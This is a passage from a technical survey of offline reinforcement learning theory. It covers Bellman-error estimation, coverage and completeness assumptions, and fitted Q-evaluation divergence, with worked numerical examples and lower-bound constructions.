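| $N$ functions | $H\sqrt{\ln N/n}$ | $H\ln N/n$ |
| Linear, $d$ features | $H\sqrt{d/n}$ | $d/n$ |
| Linear, only $s$ of $d$ features active | $H\sqrt{\kappa s\ln d/n}$ | $\kappa s\ln d/n$ |

The sparse row assumes Gaussian features, and $\kappa$ measures how strongly small groups of them are correlated. With 10 active features out of 10,000, $s\ln d$ is only 92. The analysis also covers kernel classes, which can have infinitely many features. For these classes, the critical radius depends on how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues decay. For example, if the $i$-th eigenvalue is of order $i^{-3}$, its formula gives a radius of order $n^{-3/4}$, between the slow and the fast rate.

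### The coverage assumption behind the faster bound

When realizability and completeness are exact, Theorem 5.5 of Duan and colleagues simplifies to

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat f) \le c\left[H^3\tilde C\sum_{h=1}^H\left(r_{F,h}+r_{G,h}+r_{\max,h}\right) + \frac{H^2\ln(H/\delta)}{n}\right],$$

where the three $r$ terms are critical radii for the candidates, the helpers and the maxima over next actions. For finite-dimensional linear classes, the whole expression is of order $1/n$.

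The coefficient $\tilde C$ comes from an additional assumption about policies that start either from the data distribution at any step or from the logged next states with a uniformly random first action. It assumes that any such policy reaches each state and action at a later step with probability at most $\tilde C$ times that pair's probability in the log at that step.

The assumption is there because the radius measures the distance between candidates, whereas the estimator controls their Bellman errors, and a small Bellman error doesn't always mean a small distance. Suppose the three-state log had weight 0.001 on $L$ and still 0.6 on $s$. The function $(0.9, 1, 1)$, whose only residual is at $L$, would then have a Bellman error of 0.001, but its squared distance from the truth would be more than 0.12. A run that starts from the data distribution is at $s$ with probability 0.6 and moves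 from there to $L$ half the time, so it reaches $L$ at the next step with probability 0.3. That is 300 times the log's weight on $L$, so $\tilde C$ would be at least 300.

Duan and colleagues conjecture that some such assumption is unavoidable if the bound is to use the local complexities of the separate classes. Their alternative bound avoids it by measuring the complexity of a single composite class built from the loss, $F$ and $G$, and recovers Chen and Jiang's fast rate for finite classes. But composite classes are harder to analyse for a concrete $F$. The finite-class proof didn't need extra coverage either, because it bounded the variance of each loss difference by the Bellman error, without having to show that two candidates were close. Fitted Q-iteration gets a fast bound without $\tilde C$ because each of its steps is an ordinary regression, whose loss directly controls the distance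 to the best fit.

### Many policies

For a fixed policy, or for the optimal operator, we need to consider only one $T$. But an algorithm that chooses its policy from the data needs the estimate $\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f,\pi)$ to be accurate for every policy it might choose. With a finite policy class $\Pi$, the union bound adds $\ln|\Pi|$. This term is small for a thousand policies, but the class of all deterministic policies on $S$ states has $|A|^{S}$ members. The term is then $S\ln|A|$, which is too large to be useful when the state space is large.

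Infinite policy classes need covers too. A suitable distance between two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ is the maximum of $\sum_a|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi'(a\mid s)|$ over states $s$. If this distance is at most $1/n$, the targets built from the same $f$ differ by at most $V/n$, so the rounding argument works as before.

Greedy policies don't fit this scheme well. When two actions have nearly equal values, a tiny change in the weights can switch the greedy action, and the distance between the two policies jumps from 0 to 2. Covering the value functions therefore doesn't cover their greedy policies. Xie and colleagues used greedy policies in the linear analysis in the conference version of their paper. In a later version, they acknowledge a mistake in the proof, which Jinglin Chen had pointed out, and say that correcting it would have introduced an additional dependence on the number of actions.

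They repaired the result by switching to softmax policies, which choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of a linear score. These probabilities change smoothly with the weights, so a cover of the weights gives a cover of the policies, whose log-size is again of order $d$ times a logarithm. The switch loses little value. If we multiply the action values by $\beta$ before taking exponentials, the average value of the chosen action is within $\ln|A|/\beta$ of the best. Setting $\beta = \ln|A|\sqrt n/V$ makes this gap at most $V/\sqrt n$ in each state, and the covering bound depends on $\beta$ only through a logarithm.

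The policy class can be much larger when the value functions are nonlinear. In the practical algorithm of Xie and colleagues, the policy after $t$ rounds is a softmax of the sum of $t$ fitted value functions. There may be $|F|^t$ such sums, so the log-size of the policy class grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They obtain a guarantee on the policy that improves only as $n^{-1/5}$ after balancing this growth against the benefit of more rounds. The problem does not arise for linear functions, because a sum of linear functions is linear. *On Sample-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) gives a log-covering bound of order $d\ln(1+KTb)$ for this case, with $K$ logged episodes, $T$ rounds and total rewards of size at most $b$.

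### Rewards seen only as a total

Some logs record a single score for the whole trajectory, such as whether a proof was accepted or a patient recovered, instead of a reward for each step. The targets $r + \gamma f(s')$ can't then be computed.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, handle this by treating the reward function as another unknown. Their processes have $H$ steps, no discounting and mean rewards between 0 and 1 per step. For a candidate reward function $r$ from a finite class $R$, they build targets $r_h(s,a) + f_{h+1}(s',\pi)$, subtract the smallest helper loss as usual, and add up the results over the steps. Call the total $\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f,\pi,r)$. Their Lemma 11 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all policies, rewards and value functions simultaneously satisfy

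$$\sum_{h=1}^H\|f_h - (T^\pi_r f)_h\|_\mu^2 \le 2\,\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f,\pi,r) + 4\varepsilon_{F,F} + \frac{256}{3}\cdot\frac{H^3\ln(2|\Pi||R||F|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of trajectories, $T^\pi_r$ is the Bellman operator with reward $r$, and $\varepsilon_{F,F}$ measures how far completeness fails. Completeness must now hold for every candidate reward. Apart from this requirement, an unknown reward adds only $\ln|R|$. A candidate reward is a function of the state and action, so it shifts the targets without adding noise to them.

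The constants are again large. With $H = 10$, a million trajectories, a million members in each of the three classes and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is 3.85. Over ten steps, this allows a typical residual of about 0.62 when values range from 0 to 10.

A small error in this sense shows that $f$ is consistent with $r$, but $r$ may be wrong. Ren and Xie therefore also fit the candidate rewards to the recorded scores. A second lemma bounds the mean squared difference between the predicted and true totals by twice the excess loss of $r$ over the true reward function, plus $\frac{128}{3}H^2\ln(|R|/\delta)/n$. The scores don't determine how the total divides among the steps. Moving half a point from one step to the next on every trajectory doesn't change the scores, but it also doesn't change the return of any policy that stays on those trajectories.

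The missing detail increases the amount of data needed. To find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, their algorithm needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, times a coverage coefficient and logarithms, and they prove that the $H^4$ is necessary. With a reward at each step, the known lower bound is of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Far more data can be needed if the score is 1 only when every step succeeds. If one of two actions is right at each of 30 steps and the logged actions are random, about one trajectory in a billion succeeds, and the rest give almost no information. Ren and Xie prove that the required number of trajectories can grow as $2^H$ in such problems, even though the log covers each step well.

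### Dependent rows

Ren and Xie's lemma also shows the easiest way to deal with dependence. Trajectories are independent of one another even though the rows within each one are not, so the proof applies Bernstein's inequality to one sum per trajectory. If all $nH$ rows were independent, the last term would be of order $H^2$ instead of $H^3$, so dependence increases the bound by at most a factor of $H$.

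A log that consists of one long trajectory has no independent pieces. Antos and colleagues assumed that such a log comes from a stationary process with exponential $\beta$-mixing, meaning that the dependence between past and future decays exponentially with the gap between them. Their proof divides the log into blocks and uses every other block. The skipped blocks separate the remaining ones, which makes them almost independent.

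Suppose that the dependence across a gap of $m$ rows is at most $e^{-m/10}$. We can cut 100,000 rows into 1,000 blocks of 100 and treat alternate blocks as independent, which changes any probability by at most $500\,e^{-10}$, or about 0.023. We then get the guarantee for 500 independent rows. Block length only has to grow logarithmically with the length of the log, so the rate in $n$ worsens by at most a logarithmic factor, but the loss at a realistic sample size can be severe. The mixing rate is also hard to verify from the log. Mixing can even fail for trivial reasons. If the three-state process restarts at $s$ after each run, the log alternates between $s$ and an outcome, so any row determines whether a later row is at $s$, however large the gap between them.

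Adaptive data collection breaks independence in another way, because the logging policy changes in response to earlier results, as in an adaptive trial. Nguyen-Tang and Arora allow each episode's policy to depend on all previous episodes. They replace Bernstein's inequality with Freedman's, its counterpart for martingales, which are sums whose next increment has mean zero given the past.

The replacement fits the earlier derivation closely. Let $X_i$ be the loss difference $(f-y)^2-(Tf-y)^2$ in row $i$. Given the past and the current state and action, its mean is the squared residual $(f-Tf)^2$ at that state and action, and its second moment is at most $4V^2$ times that mean. These facts rely on the Markov property and don't need independent rows. One form of Freedman's inequality then gives, for a fixed $f$ and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

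$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(f-Tf\right)^2(s_i,a_i) \le 1.57\,\bar X_f + 12.6\,\frac{V^2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The fast rate holds without any mixing condition. A union bound or a cover extends the result to all candidates, and completeness lets us replace $\bar X_f$ with $\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f)$ as before. The left side, however, is an average over the logged pairs. Mixing or independent trajectories let us relate that average to a long-run distribution $\mu$. An analyst who only wants to know whether a candidate is consistent on the logged states does not need either condition.

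### When another loss does better

The bounds above treat all targets as equally noisy. The exact second moment of $X$, given the state and action, is

$$(f-Tf)^2\left[(f-Tf)^2 + 4\operatorname{Var}(y\mid s,a)\right],$$

which can be far below $4V^2(f-Tf)^2$ when the target is nearly deterministic. Unweighted squared loss doesn't take advantage of this, and a few noisy states can dominate the error. Variance-weighted regression divides each row's loss by an estimate of its noise. Suppose that two states have the same unknown mean target and equally many rows, with noise variances of 0.01 and 0.25. The plain average has variance $0.13/n$, and the weighted average has variance $0.019/n$, almost seven times less.

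If the corrected estimate weights both the candidate's and the helper's losses by $w(s,a)$, it estimates $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w\,(f-Tf)^2]$ instead of the original Bellman error. The noise also depends on $f$, so the ideal weights differ between candidates. Scores computed with different weights aren't comparable, so a ranking should use the same weights for all candidates. It is safer to use weights only when fitting each helper and leave the final losses unweighted.

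Log-loss, or binary cross-entropy, adapts to low noise near the ends of the range without separate variance estimates. Scale all values to lie between 0 and 1. If the mean target is $m$ and the prediction is $p$, the excess log-loss is

$$m\ln\frac{m}{p} + (1-m)\ln\frac{1-m}{1-p}.$$

Suppose this excess is 0.001. With log-loss, the prediction can then be off by at most 0.001 when $m = 0$ and by at most 0.022 when $m = 0.5$. The same excess in squared loss allows an error of 0.032 in both cases, so log-loss loses most of its advantage when $m = 0.5$.

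This explains the small-cost guarantees of Wang, Kallus and Sun. If the value is an expected cost and the best policy incurs almost none, the relevant means are close to zero, where log-loss is most precise. Ayoub, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved such a guarantee for fitted Q-iteration in *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch Reinforcement Learning*. With log-loss, the number of samples the algorithm needs scales with the accumulated cost of the optimal policy. In their experiments, the log-loss version also needed fewer samples than the squared-loss version on problems where the optimal policy reliably reaches the goal.

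As before, subtracting a helper's log-loss from a candidate's cancels the noise. With a complete helper class and unlimited data, the result is the average excess log-loss of $f$ relative to $Tf$. This is at least twice the squared Bellman error, so a small value is still good evidence that the Bellman error is small. For $(0.45, 0.5, 0.5)$ in the three-state process, it is 0.277, against a Bellman error of 0.1. But the measure is infinite for a candidate that predicts exactly 0 where the true target mean is positive, however small that mean is. Squared loss penalizes such a mistake only slightly when the mean is small, so the two criteria can rank the same candidates differently.

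## What completeness contributes

Most of the upper bounds on the true Bellman error so far have assumed completeness, which means that the helper class $G$ contains $Tf$ for every candidate $f$ in $F$. Nobody can check this directly, because $Tf$ is unknown, and for a class of neural networks it's unlikely to hold exactly.

Without this assumption, the smallest helper loss exceeds the noise by the squared distance from $Tf$ to the nearest helper, so as the log grows,

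$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f) \;\longrightarrow\; \mathcal{E}(f) - \min_{g\in G}\|g-Tf\|_\mu^2.$$

The correction therefore replaces the upward bias of the squared TD loss with a downward one. Zanette (2022), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, says it's unclear in general which bias is worse.

The true Q-function has zero Bellman error, so the limit of its estimated error is zero or less whatever $G$ contains. A threshold test that allows for sampling error will still accept it, but may also accept functions that are badly wrong.

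### A wrong function with an estimate of zero

In the three-state process, the true function is $Q = (0.45, 0, 1)$. The candidate $f' = (0.9, 0.5, 1.5)$ is too high in every state. Its average value over $L$ and $R$ is 1, so $Tf' = (0.9, 0, 1)$. The residual is $(0, 0.5, 0.5)$, and $\mathcal{E}(f') = 0.1$.

Now let $F = G = \{Q, f'\}$. The squared distance from $Tf'$ is $0.6 \times 0.45^2 = 0.1215$ to $Q$ and 0.1 to $f'$. The nearest helper is therefore $f'$, and the limit of the estimate for $f'$ is $0.1 - 0.1 = 0$. The limit for $Q$ is also zero, so the estimate can't distinguish the true function from one that doubles the value of the start state. With unlimited data, $f'$ is also a fixed point of fitted Q-iteration.

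A longer log makes this worse. In the earlier ten-row log, where four of the six moves from $s$ led to $L$, the estimate is about 0.06 for $f'$ and zero for $Q$. The analyst would choose correctly, but only because the log is unrepresentative. On a long log, $f'$ almost certainly fits its own targets better than $Q$ fits them, and the estimate for $f'$ is then exactly zero.

The uncorrected loss works better for this pair of functions. The limit of the squared TD loss is 0.1215 for $Q$ and 0.2215 for $f'$. Both have the same amount of noise, so the difference comes only from their Bellman error.

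A poor choice of helper class can even give the wrong function the lowest estimate. If $G$ contained only $Q$, the limit for $f'$ would be $0.1 - 0.1215 = -0.0215$, below $Q$'s limit of zero. Including all the candidates in $G$ prevents this, because no estimate can then be negative, so $Q$'s limit of zero is at least tied for the lowest.

Adding the missing function $h = (0.9, 0, 1)$ to $G$ repairs the estimate. The distance from $Tf'$ to the nearest helper is then zero, and the limit for $f'$ rises to its true Bellman error, 0.1. The enlarged class $\{Q, f', h\}$ is also closed under $T$, because $Tf' = h$, $Th = Q$ and $TQ = Q$. If we also use it as the candidate class, $Q$ is the only candidate with zero Bellman error, since $h$ has an error of 0.1215.

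The chain from $f'$ to $h$ to $Q$ is an instance of Chen and Jiang's observation that a finite class closed under $T$ must contain the true Q-function. Each application of $T$ stays in the class and shrinks the largest distance to $Q$ by at least a factor of $\gamma$. Functions in a finite class can have only finitely many distances to $Q$, so the distance must eventually reach zero. This argument needs closure at every state and action, and Xie and colleagues point out that it can fail if closure holds only on the states in the log.

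### Approximate completeness

Suppose $G$ doesn't contain every $Tf$, but for each $f$ in $F$ it contains a function within squared distance $\varepsilon$ of $Tf$ under $\mu$. The Bernstein argument then needs one more step.

Let $g_f$ be the helper nearest to $Tf$. In each row, the difference $(g_f-y)^2 - (Tf-y)^2$ has mean $\|g_f - Tf\|_\mu^2 \le \varepsilon$, and its variance is at most $4V^2$ times its mean. Bernstein's inequality, with the same split of the square root as before, gives

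$$\hat L(g_f;f) \le \hat L(Tf;f) + \frac32\,\varepsilon + \frac{14}{3}\cdot\frac{V^2\Lambda}{n}.$$

The best helper's loss is no larger than that of $g_f$. The average $\bar X_f = \hat L(f;f) - \hat L(Tf;f)$ therefore exceeds $\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f)$ by at most $\frac32\varepsilon + \frac{14}{3}V^2\Lambda/n$. The earlier proof showed that $\mathcal{E}(f) \le 2\bar X_f + \frac{28}{3}V^2\Lambda/n$, and substituting gives

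$$\mathcal{E}(f) \le 2\,\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f) + 3\varepsilon + \frac{56}{3}\cdot\frac{V^2\Lambda}{n}.$$

This step adds one event per candidate to the union bound, and the factor of 4 inside $\Lambda$ accounts for these events. If $F$ contains the true Q-function, the minimiser of the estimate satisfies $\mathcal{E}(\hat f) \le 3\varepsilon + 28V^2\Lambda/n$.

More data shrinks the last term but not $3\varepsilon$. In the earlier numerical example, with $V = 1$ and a million functions in each class, a violation of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ contributes 0.03 to the bound for the minimiser. The statistical term falls to 0.03 at about 30,000 rows, and beyond that point improving the helper class tightens the bound more than adding rows does.

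The coefficient 3 comes from how the proof splits the square roots. With unlimited data, $\mathcal{E}(f)$ exceeds the limit of the estimate by at most $\varepsilon$, and by exactly $\varepsilon$ for $f'$ in the two-function class.

Chen and Jiang don't split the square root, so their bound on the policy has an extra term that shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$. They note that this term is a geometric mean of the approximation error and the fast-rate term, so it can't dominate both. By contrast, the $n^{-1/4}$ term in Munos and Szepesvári's 2008 analysis of fitted value iteration remains even when there is no approximation error.

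### Violations that shrink with the Bellman error

The distance from $Tf$ to the class matters when $f$ is a plausible candidate, but $\varepsilon$ measures that distance for the worst function in $F$, which the estimator may easily reject.

Zanette makes this precise for $G = F$ with a local version of the inherent Bellman error. It is the largest distance from $Tf$ to the class, but only over functions whose residual has norm at most $r$:

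$$\mathcal{I}(r) = \sup_{f\in F:\ \|f-Tf\|_\mu\le r}\ \inf_{g\in F}\|g-Tf\|_\mu.$$

As $r$ grows, $\mathcal{I}(r)$ approaches the ordinary inherent Bellman error. It is at most $r$, because $f$ itself is in the class and is within $r$ of $Tf$. If the class contains the true Q-function, $\mathcal{I}(0) = 0$. How fast $\mathcal{I}(r)$ falls as $r$ goes to zero determines how much the lack of completeness matters.

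A simple condition of this kind is that, for some fraction $\rho < 1$, the squared distance from $Tf$ to $G$ is at most $\rho\,\mathcal{E}(f)$ for every $f$. The limit of the estimate is then at least $(1-\rho)\mathcal{E}(f)$, so a function with a positive Bellman error can't have a limit of zero. If we repeat the derivation with a split that depends on $\rho$, we get

$$\mathcal{E}(f) \le \frac{2}{1-\rho}\left[\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f) + \left(\frac{8(1+\rho)}{1-\rho}+\frac43\right)\frac{V^2\Lambda}{n}\right].$$

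At $\rho = 0$, this is the previous bound with $\varepsilon = 0$. The bound no longer includes an error that remains with unlimited data, but the amount of data required grows quickly with $\rho$. To keep the statistical term the same, $\rho = 0.5$ requires about five times as many rows as $\rho = 0$, and $\rho = 0.9$ requires about 160 times as many.

The class of multiples $\theta\phi$ of $\phi = (0.45, 0, 1)$ in the three-state process shows how different the two measures, $\rho$ and $\varepsilon$, can be. The Bellman error is $0.2(\theta-1)^2$, and the estimate converges to about $0.124(\theta-1)^2$. The estimate therefore misses 38 per cent of the error at every $\theta$, so $\rho = 0.38$, but it still ranks all the candidates correctly. With $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the worst-case violation is $\varepsilon = 0.076$. The additive bound then allows an error of 0.23, although no function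 in the class has a Bellman error above 0.2.

In the two-function class $\{Q, f'\}$, by contrast, $\rho = 1$ and the multiplicative bound gives no guarantee. Zanette describes the result as covering cases between complete classes and extreme violations of completeness, for which others have proved exponential lower bounds. The analysis also applies to the solutions that temporal-difference algorithms reach when they converge.

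### What a violation costs in the policy

Published guarantees differ in how they measure the violation of completeness. Chen and Jiang use a mean squared error, like $\varepsilon$ above, as do Xie and colleagues, while other authors use the distance itself. If $\eta$ is the distance, then $\varepsilon = \eta^2$ when $G = F$, so a $\sqrt\varepsilon$ term in one paper is the same as an $\eta$ term in another.

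In these units, several results agree. The approximation term in Chen and Jiang's bound on the loss from following the learned policy is proportional to $\eta$, for both the min-max method and fitted Q-iteration. The bound of Xie and colleagues for choosing a policy is also proportional to $\eta$, and they measure the violation only under $\mu$. For linear fitted Q-evaluation, Chang and colleagues bound the error in a policy's predicted value, and the violation contributes

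$$\frac{4\sqrt{C}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\eta,$$

where $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state-action pair and how often the log contains it. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor in front of $\eta$ is at least 400. Even with $C = 1$, a violation of 0.01 adds 4 to the bound, in a setting where returns lie between $-10$ and 10. If the violation is exactly zero, this term disappears, even when $C$ is infinite.

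The policy guarantees rely on a second strong assumption. Munos and Szepesvári's bound, which is also linear in $\eta$, and Chen and Jiang's bound both require the log to cover everything any policy might visit. Xie and colleagues need good coverage only of the policy they want to match, but they assume approximate completeness under $T^\pi$ for every policy $\pi$ in their class.

Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study linear functions with neither of these assumptions. The class is nearly closed only under the operator with the maximum, and the log covers only a comparison policy. Their processes have $H$ steps and $d$ features. They give an efficient algorithm whose policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most

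$$\mathscr{C}\cdot\operatorname{poly}(d,H)\left(\sqrt{\eta}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

on average, where $\mathscr{C}$ measures how well the logged features cover the comparison policy's average feature vector. This was the first such guarantee even for $\eta = 0$.

They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the square root. With two steps, two features and four actions, every offline algorithm has some process on which its shortfall is at least of order $\sqrt\eta + 1/\sqrt n$, even though the log covers the comparison policy well. An inherent Bellman error of 0.0001 can therefore lead to a shortfall on the order of 0.01. Because the bound applies to every algorithm, a better estimate of the Bellman error wouldn't avoid it.

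A simplified example shows the source of the difficulty. At the second step, an action with features $(x_1, x_2)$ has reward $\pm x_1 + x_2$. The two actions have features $(1,\ 1-\eta/2)$ and $(-1,\ 1+\eta/2)$ in one possible state, and $(1,\ 1+\eta/2)$ and $(-1,\ 1-\eta/2)$ in another. Neither the sign nor the state can be determined from the log. Choosing at random earns 1 on average. A policy that maximises $x_2$, the known part of the reward, chooses its action based on the tiny difference $\eta$, and earns only $\eta/2$ if the sign is unfavourable.

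Choosing actions at random solves this example but loses reward in other processes. As a compromise, Golowich and Moitra's algorithm adds normal noise, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt\eta$, to the weights of a linear policy before picking an action. In online learning, where the algorithm can collect new data, the loss can be linear in $\eta$. Their lower bound uses a comparison policy that isn't optimal, and they leave open whether a linear dependence is possible when that policy is optimal.

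### When completeness holds

Completeness holds if $G$ contains every function of the state and action, but this is practical only for small problems. In larger problems, completeness requires some structure in the environment or in the class.

In a linear MDP, the transition probabilities and expected rewards are linear in known features:

$$P(s'\mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s'), \qquad R(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta_R.$$

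For any function $f$, whether or not it is linear itself,

$$(Tf)(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\left(\theta_R + \gamma\sum_{s'}\psi(s')f(s')\right),$$

so the linear functions of $\phi$ are closed under $T$. A low-rank MDP has the same structure with unknown features. Jiang and Xie note that if the right features belong to a known collection, the union of the corresponding linear classes is still complete. In a careful analysis, the weights also have to stay bounded, because a Bellman update can make them longer.

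A linear MDP is more than completeness requires, because it restricts the images of all functions and not only those in the class. For a fixed policy $\pi$, Chang and colleagues show that closure essentially amounts to two linear relations on the data distribution, apart from conditions on the size of the weights:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s',\pi)\mid s,a\right] = M\phi(s,a), \qquad R(s,a) = w^\top\phi(s,a).$$

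The single feature $\phi = (0.45, 0, 1)$ fails both. At $s$, the discounted average of the next feature is 0.45, which requires $M = 1$, while at $R$ the process ends, which requires $M = 0$. The rewards would need $w = 0$ at $s$ and $w = 1$ at $R$. Requiring closure under every policy at once is much more restrictive. As Golowich and Moitra point out, if each state has at least two distinct feature vectors, this requirement forces the process to be a linear MDP.

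State abstraction can also produce a complete class. It sorts states into groups and restricts the class to functions that are constant on each group. Chen and Jiang prove that such a class is complete exactly when the grouping is a bisimulation, meaning that for every action, all states in a group have the same reward and the same probability of moving to each group.

Realizability is a weaker requirement, because the states in a group only need to have equal true values. Suppose one state gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the process, while another gives no reward but leads to a reward of 1 on the next step. At $\gamma = 0.9$, both are worth 0.9, so a class that merges them can contain the true Q-function. But $T$ maps the zero function to the immediate rewards, 0.9 and 0, which the class can't represent.

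For approximate bisimulations, let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest difference in reward within a group, and $\epsilon_P$ the largest total difference in the probabilities of moving to the groups. Chen and Jiang show that the violation of completeness, measured at the worst state and action, lies between

$$\max\left\{\frac{\epsilon_R}{2},\ \frac{\gamma\epsilon_P V}{4}\right\} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\epsilon_R}{2} + \frac{\gamma\epsilon_P V}{4}.$$

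Merging $L$ and $R$ in the three-state process gives $\epsilon_R = 1$ and $\epsilon_P = 0$, so the violation is exactly 0.5.

We can also construct a complete pair of classes from a finite set $\mathcal{M}$ of possible environments that contains the true one. Let $F$ contain the optimal Q-function of every model in $\mathcal{M}$, and let $G$ contain the image of each of these functions under every model's Bellman operator. One of those operators is the true one, so $G$ contains $Tf$ for every $f$ in $F$. $G$ has at most $|\mathcal{M}|^2$ helpers, so a thousand models give at most a million, and $\Lambda$ is about 25 at $\delta = 0.05$. The construction requires no special structure in the environment, but we have to specify a set of models that includes the true one, and the computation may be infeasible. If a single class serves both roles, Jiang and Xie describe enlarging it in this way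 repeatedly, for roughly as many rounds as the effective horizon, which gives approximate completeness.

### Why a larger class can be worse

In supervised learning, the usual remedy for a function class that fits poorly is a larger class. Adding functions may increase overfitting, but it can't make the best function in the class worse. Adding functions to $F$ also preserves realizability, since it never removes the true Q-function.

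Enlarging $F$ can break completeness when $G = F$, because each new function brings a new image that the class must also contain. In the three-state process, the class $\{Q\}$ is complete, but adding $f'$ breaks completeness, with a squared violation of 0.1, and then adding $h$ restores it. Chang and colleagues similarly point out that adding more features, or moving to polynomial or kernel features, doesn't necessarily reduce the violation. Widening the network in response to poor results can therefore make the problem worse.

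Linear MDPs are an exception. Every function has a linear image there, so adding nonlinear functions to the class leaves it complete.

A separate helper class $G$ avoids this problem. If $F$ is fixed, enlarging $G$ can only bring it closer to containing the Bellman images of the functions in $F$, so completeness is a milder assumption when the goal is only to compare trained networks.

### Divergence of fitted Q-evaluation

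Fitted Q-evaluation depends on completeness even more directly. If the class can't represent the image of one round's fit under the Bellman operator, the next round starts from a distorted version of that image. Jiang and Xie credit the classic example of divergence to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996).

A variant of the three-state process is enough to produce divergence, even with unlimited data. Set all rewards to zero, so the true Q-function is zero everywhere, and let the log have weight 0.9 on $s$ and 0.05 each on $L$ and $R$. The class consists of the functions $(\theta, 3\theta, 3\theta)$, which includes the true function at $\theta = 0$. If the current parameter is $\theta_k$, the targets are $0.9 \times 3\theta_k = 2.7\theta_k$ at $s$ and zero at $L$ and $R$. The next round minimises

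$$0.9\,(\theta - 2.7\theta_k)^2 + 0.1\,(3\theta)^2,$$

which gives $\theta_{k+1} = 1.35\,\theta_k$. Starting from $\theta_0 = 1$, the parameter is about 20 after ten rounds and about 400 after twenty.

The exact operator maps $(\theta, 3\theta, 3\theta)$ to $(2.7\theta, 0, 0)$ and then to zero. The one-parameter class can't represent the intermediate function, so the regression fits a compromise between a high target at $s$ and zero targets elsewhere. The log has so many rows from $s$ that this compromise is larger than the original function. Adding the feature $(1, 0, 0)$ makes the class complete, and fitted Q-evaluation then reaches the true Q-function in two rounds.

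Limiting the range of the values doesn't solve the problem. If $\theta$ must lie between 0 and 1, the iteration stops at $\theta = 1$, because the best unconstrained fit to the targets built from the function at $\theta = 1$ is $\theta = 1.35$, and 1 is the closest allowed value. The function $(1, 3, 3)$ is then a fixed point, so its estimated Bellman error is zero when $G = F$, although its true Bellman error is about 3.5.

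Without the restriction on $\theta$, the min-max method succeeds but the iteration fails. The estimated Bellman error converges to about $0.22\,\theta^2$, which is smallest at the true value, $\theta = 0$. But the true Bellman error is about $3.5\,\theta^2$, so the limit is only 6 per cent of the true error. This corresponds to $\rho = 0.94$, where the multiplicative bound requires a very large amount of data.

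Under completeness, the function class contains the true regression function for every round of fitted Q-evaluation, so each round adds only sampling error. Discounting reduces the effect of errors from earlier rounds, and with adequate coverage the total error stays bounded. Chen and Jiang prove their guarantee for fitted Q-iteration this way, without requiring the iteration to converge.

The instability also occurs with learned features. Chang and colleagues ran linear fitted Q-evaluation on control tasks with image inputs, using features from two established representation-learning methods, CURL and SPR. In some cases, the prediction error grew very large over successive rounds. They then trained features to satisfy the two linear relations above and to spread the logged data over all feature directions, and the predictions were more stable. When they removed either goal, the error again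 grew very large.

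## What can be learned when completeness fails

Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that realizability and good coverage are not enough for offline learning in large state spaces. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved this conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. A method that does not assume completeness must therefore assume something else about the log, the candidates or the states the policy visits. Many of these methods also guarantee something other than a small Bellman error.

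### The lower bound

The theorem uses a strong form of coverage called concentrability, which requires that at every step, every policy reaches each state-action pair with probability at most $C$ times that pair's probability under the data distribution. For every $S \ge 9$ and every discount factor above 1/2, there is a family of processes with at most $S$ states and two actions, a class of two candidate functions and a data distribution with $C \le 16$. The class contains the Q-function of every policy. Yet any algorithm that uses fewer than $cS^{1/3}$ transitions falls short of the optimal return by at least $c'/(1-\gamma)$ on some process in the family, where $c$ and $c'$ are constants.

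In these processes, only the action in the start state matters. Action 1 leads to a state with a known reward. Action 2 leads to a random state in a hidden "planted" subset of a large collection of intermediate states. From a planted state, the process moves to $X$, which gives reward 1 at every step, or to $Y$, which gives no reward. No policy can reach the unplanted states, but the log contains them. They lead to $Y$ or to another state, $Z$. The log has no rows that start in $Z$, so the learner never sees $Z$'s reward.

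| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted share of intermediate states | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability of $X$ from a planted state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability of $Z$ from an unplanted state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward at $Z$ | 1/3 | 1 |
| Logged moves to $X$, $Y$, $Z$ | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Better action at the start | 1 | 2 |

The two families produce the same mix of next states, so the learner can only tell them apart by finding out which intermediate states are planted. Each logged use of action 2 reveals one planted state, but not where that state leads. To learn that, the learner needs another row that starts from the same state, which almost never happens in a huge state space.

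All intermediate states have the same true value, so two functions are enough for realizability. Let $f_1$ be the true function in family 1. In a process from family 2, its residual is $-\frac{\gamma}{4(1-\gamma)}$ at planted states and $\frac{\gamma}{12(1-\gamma)}$ at unplanted ones. A quarter of the states are planted, so these residuals average to zero. A helper that gives every intermediate state the same value can't detect them, so with $G = F$ the estimated Bellman error of $f_1$ converges to zero. A complete helper class would need a separate function for every possible planted set. The logarithm of its size would be roughly proportional to $S$, and so would $\Lambda$.

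In the proof, $c$ is about 1/20, so for a trillion states the theorem applies only to logs of up to 500 rows. A log with many times $\sqrt S$ rows would contain enough repeated states for a learner to tell the families apart. The theorem still excludes any guarantee that depends only on coverage, the horizon and the size of the class, because $S$ can be as large as we like.

Unreachable states in the log may look like an artificial difficulty, so Foster and colleagues prove a second theorem for logs that a mixture of policies could have produced. They stack many layers of planted and unplanted states, which makes $Z$ reachable but extremely unlikely. An algorithm then needs at least on the order of

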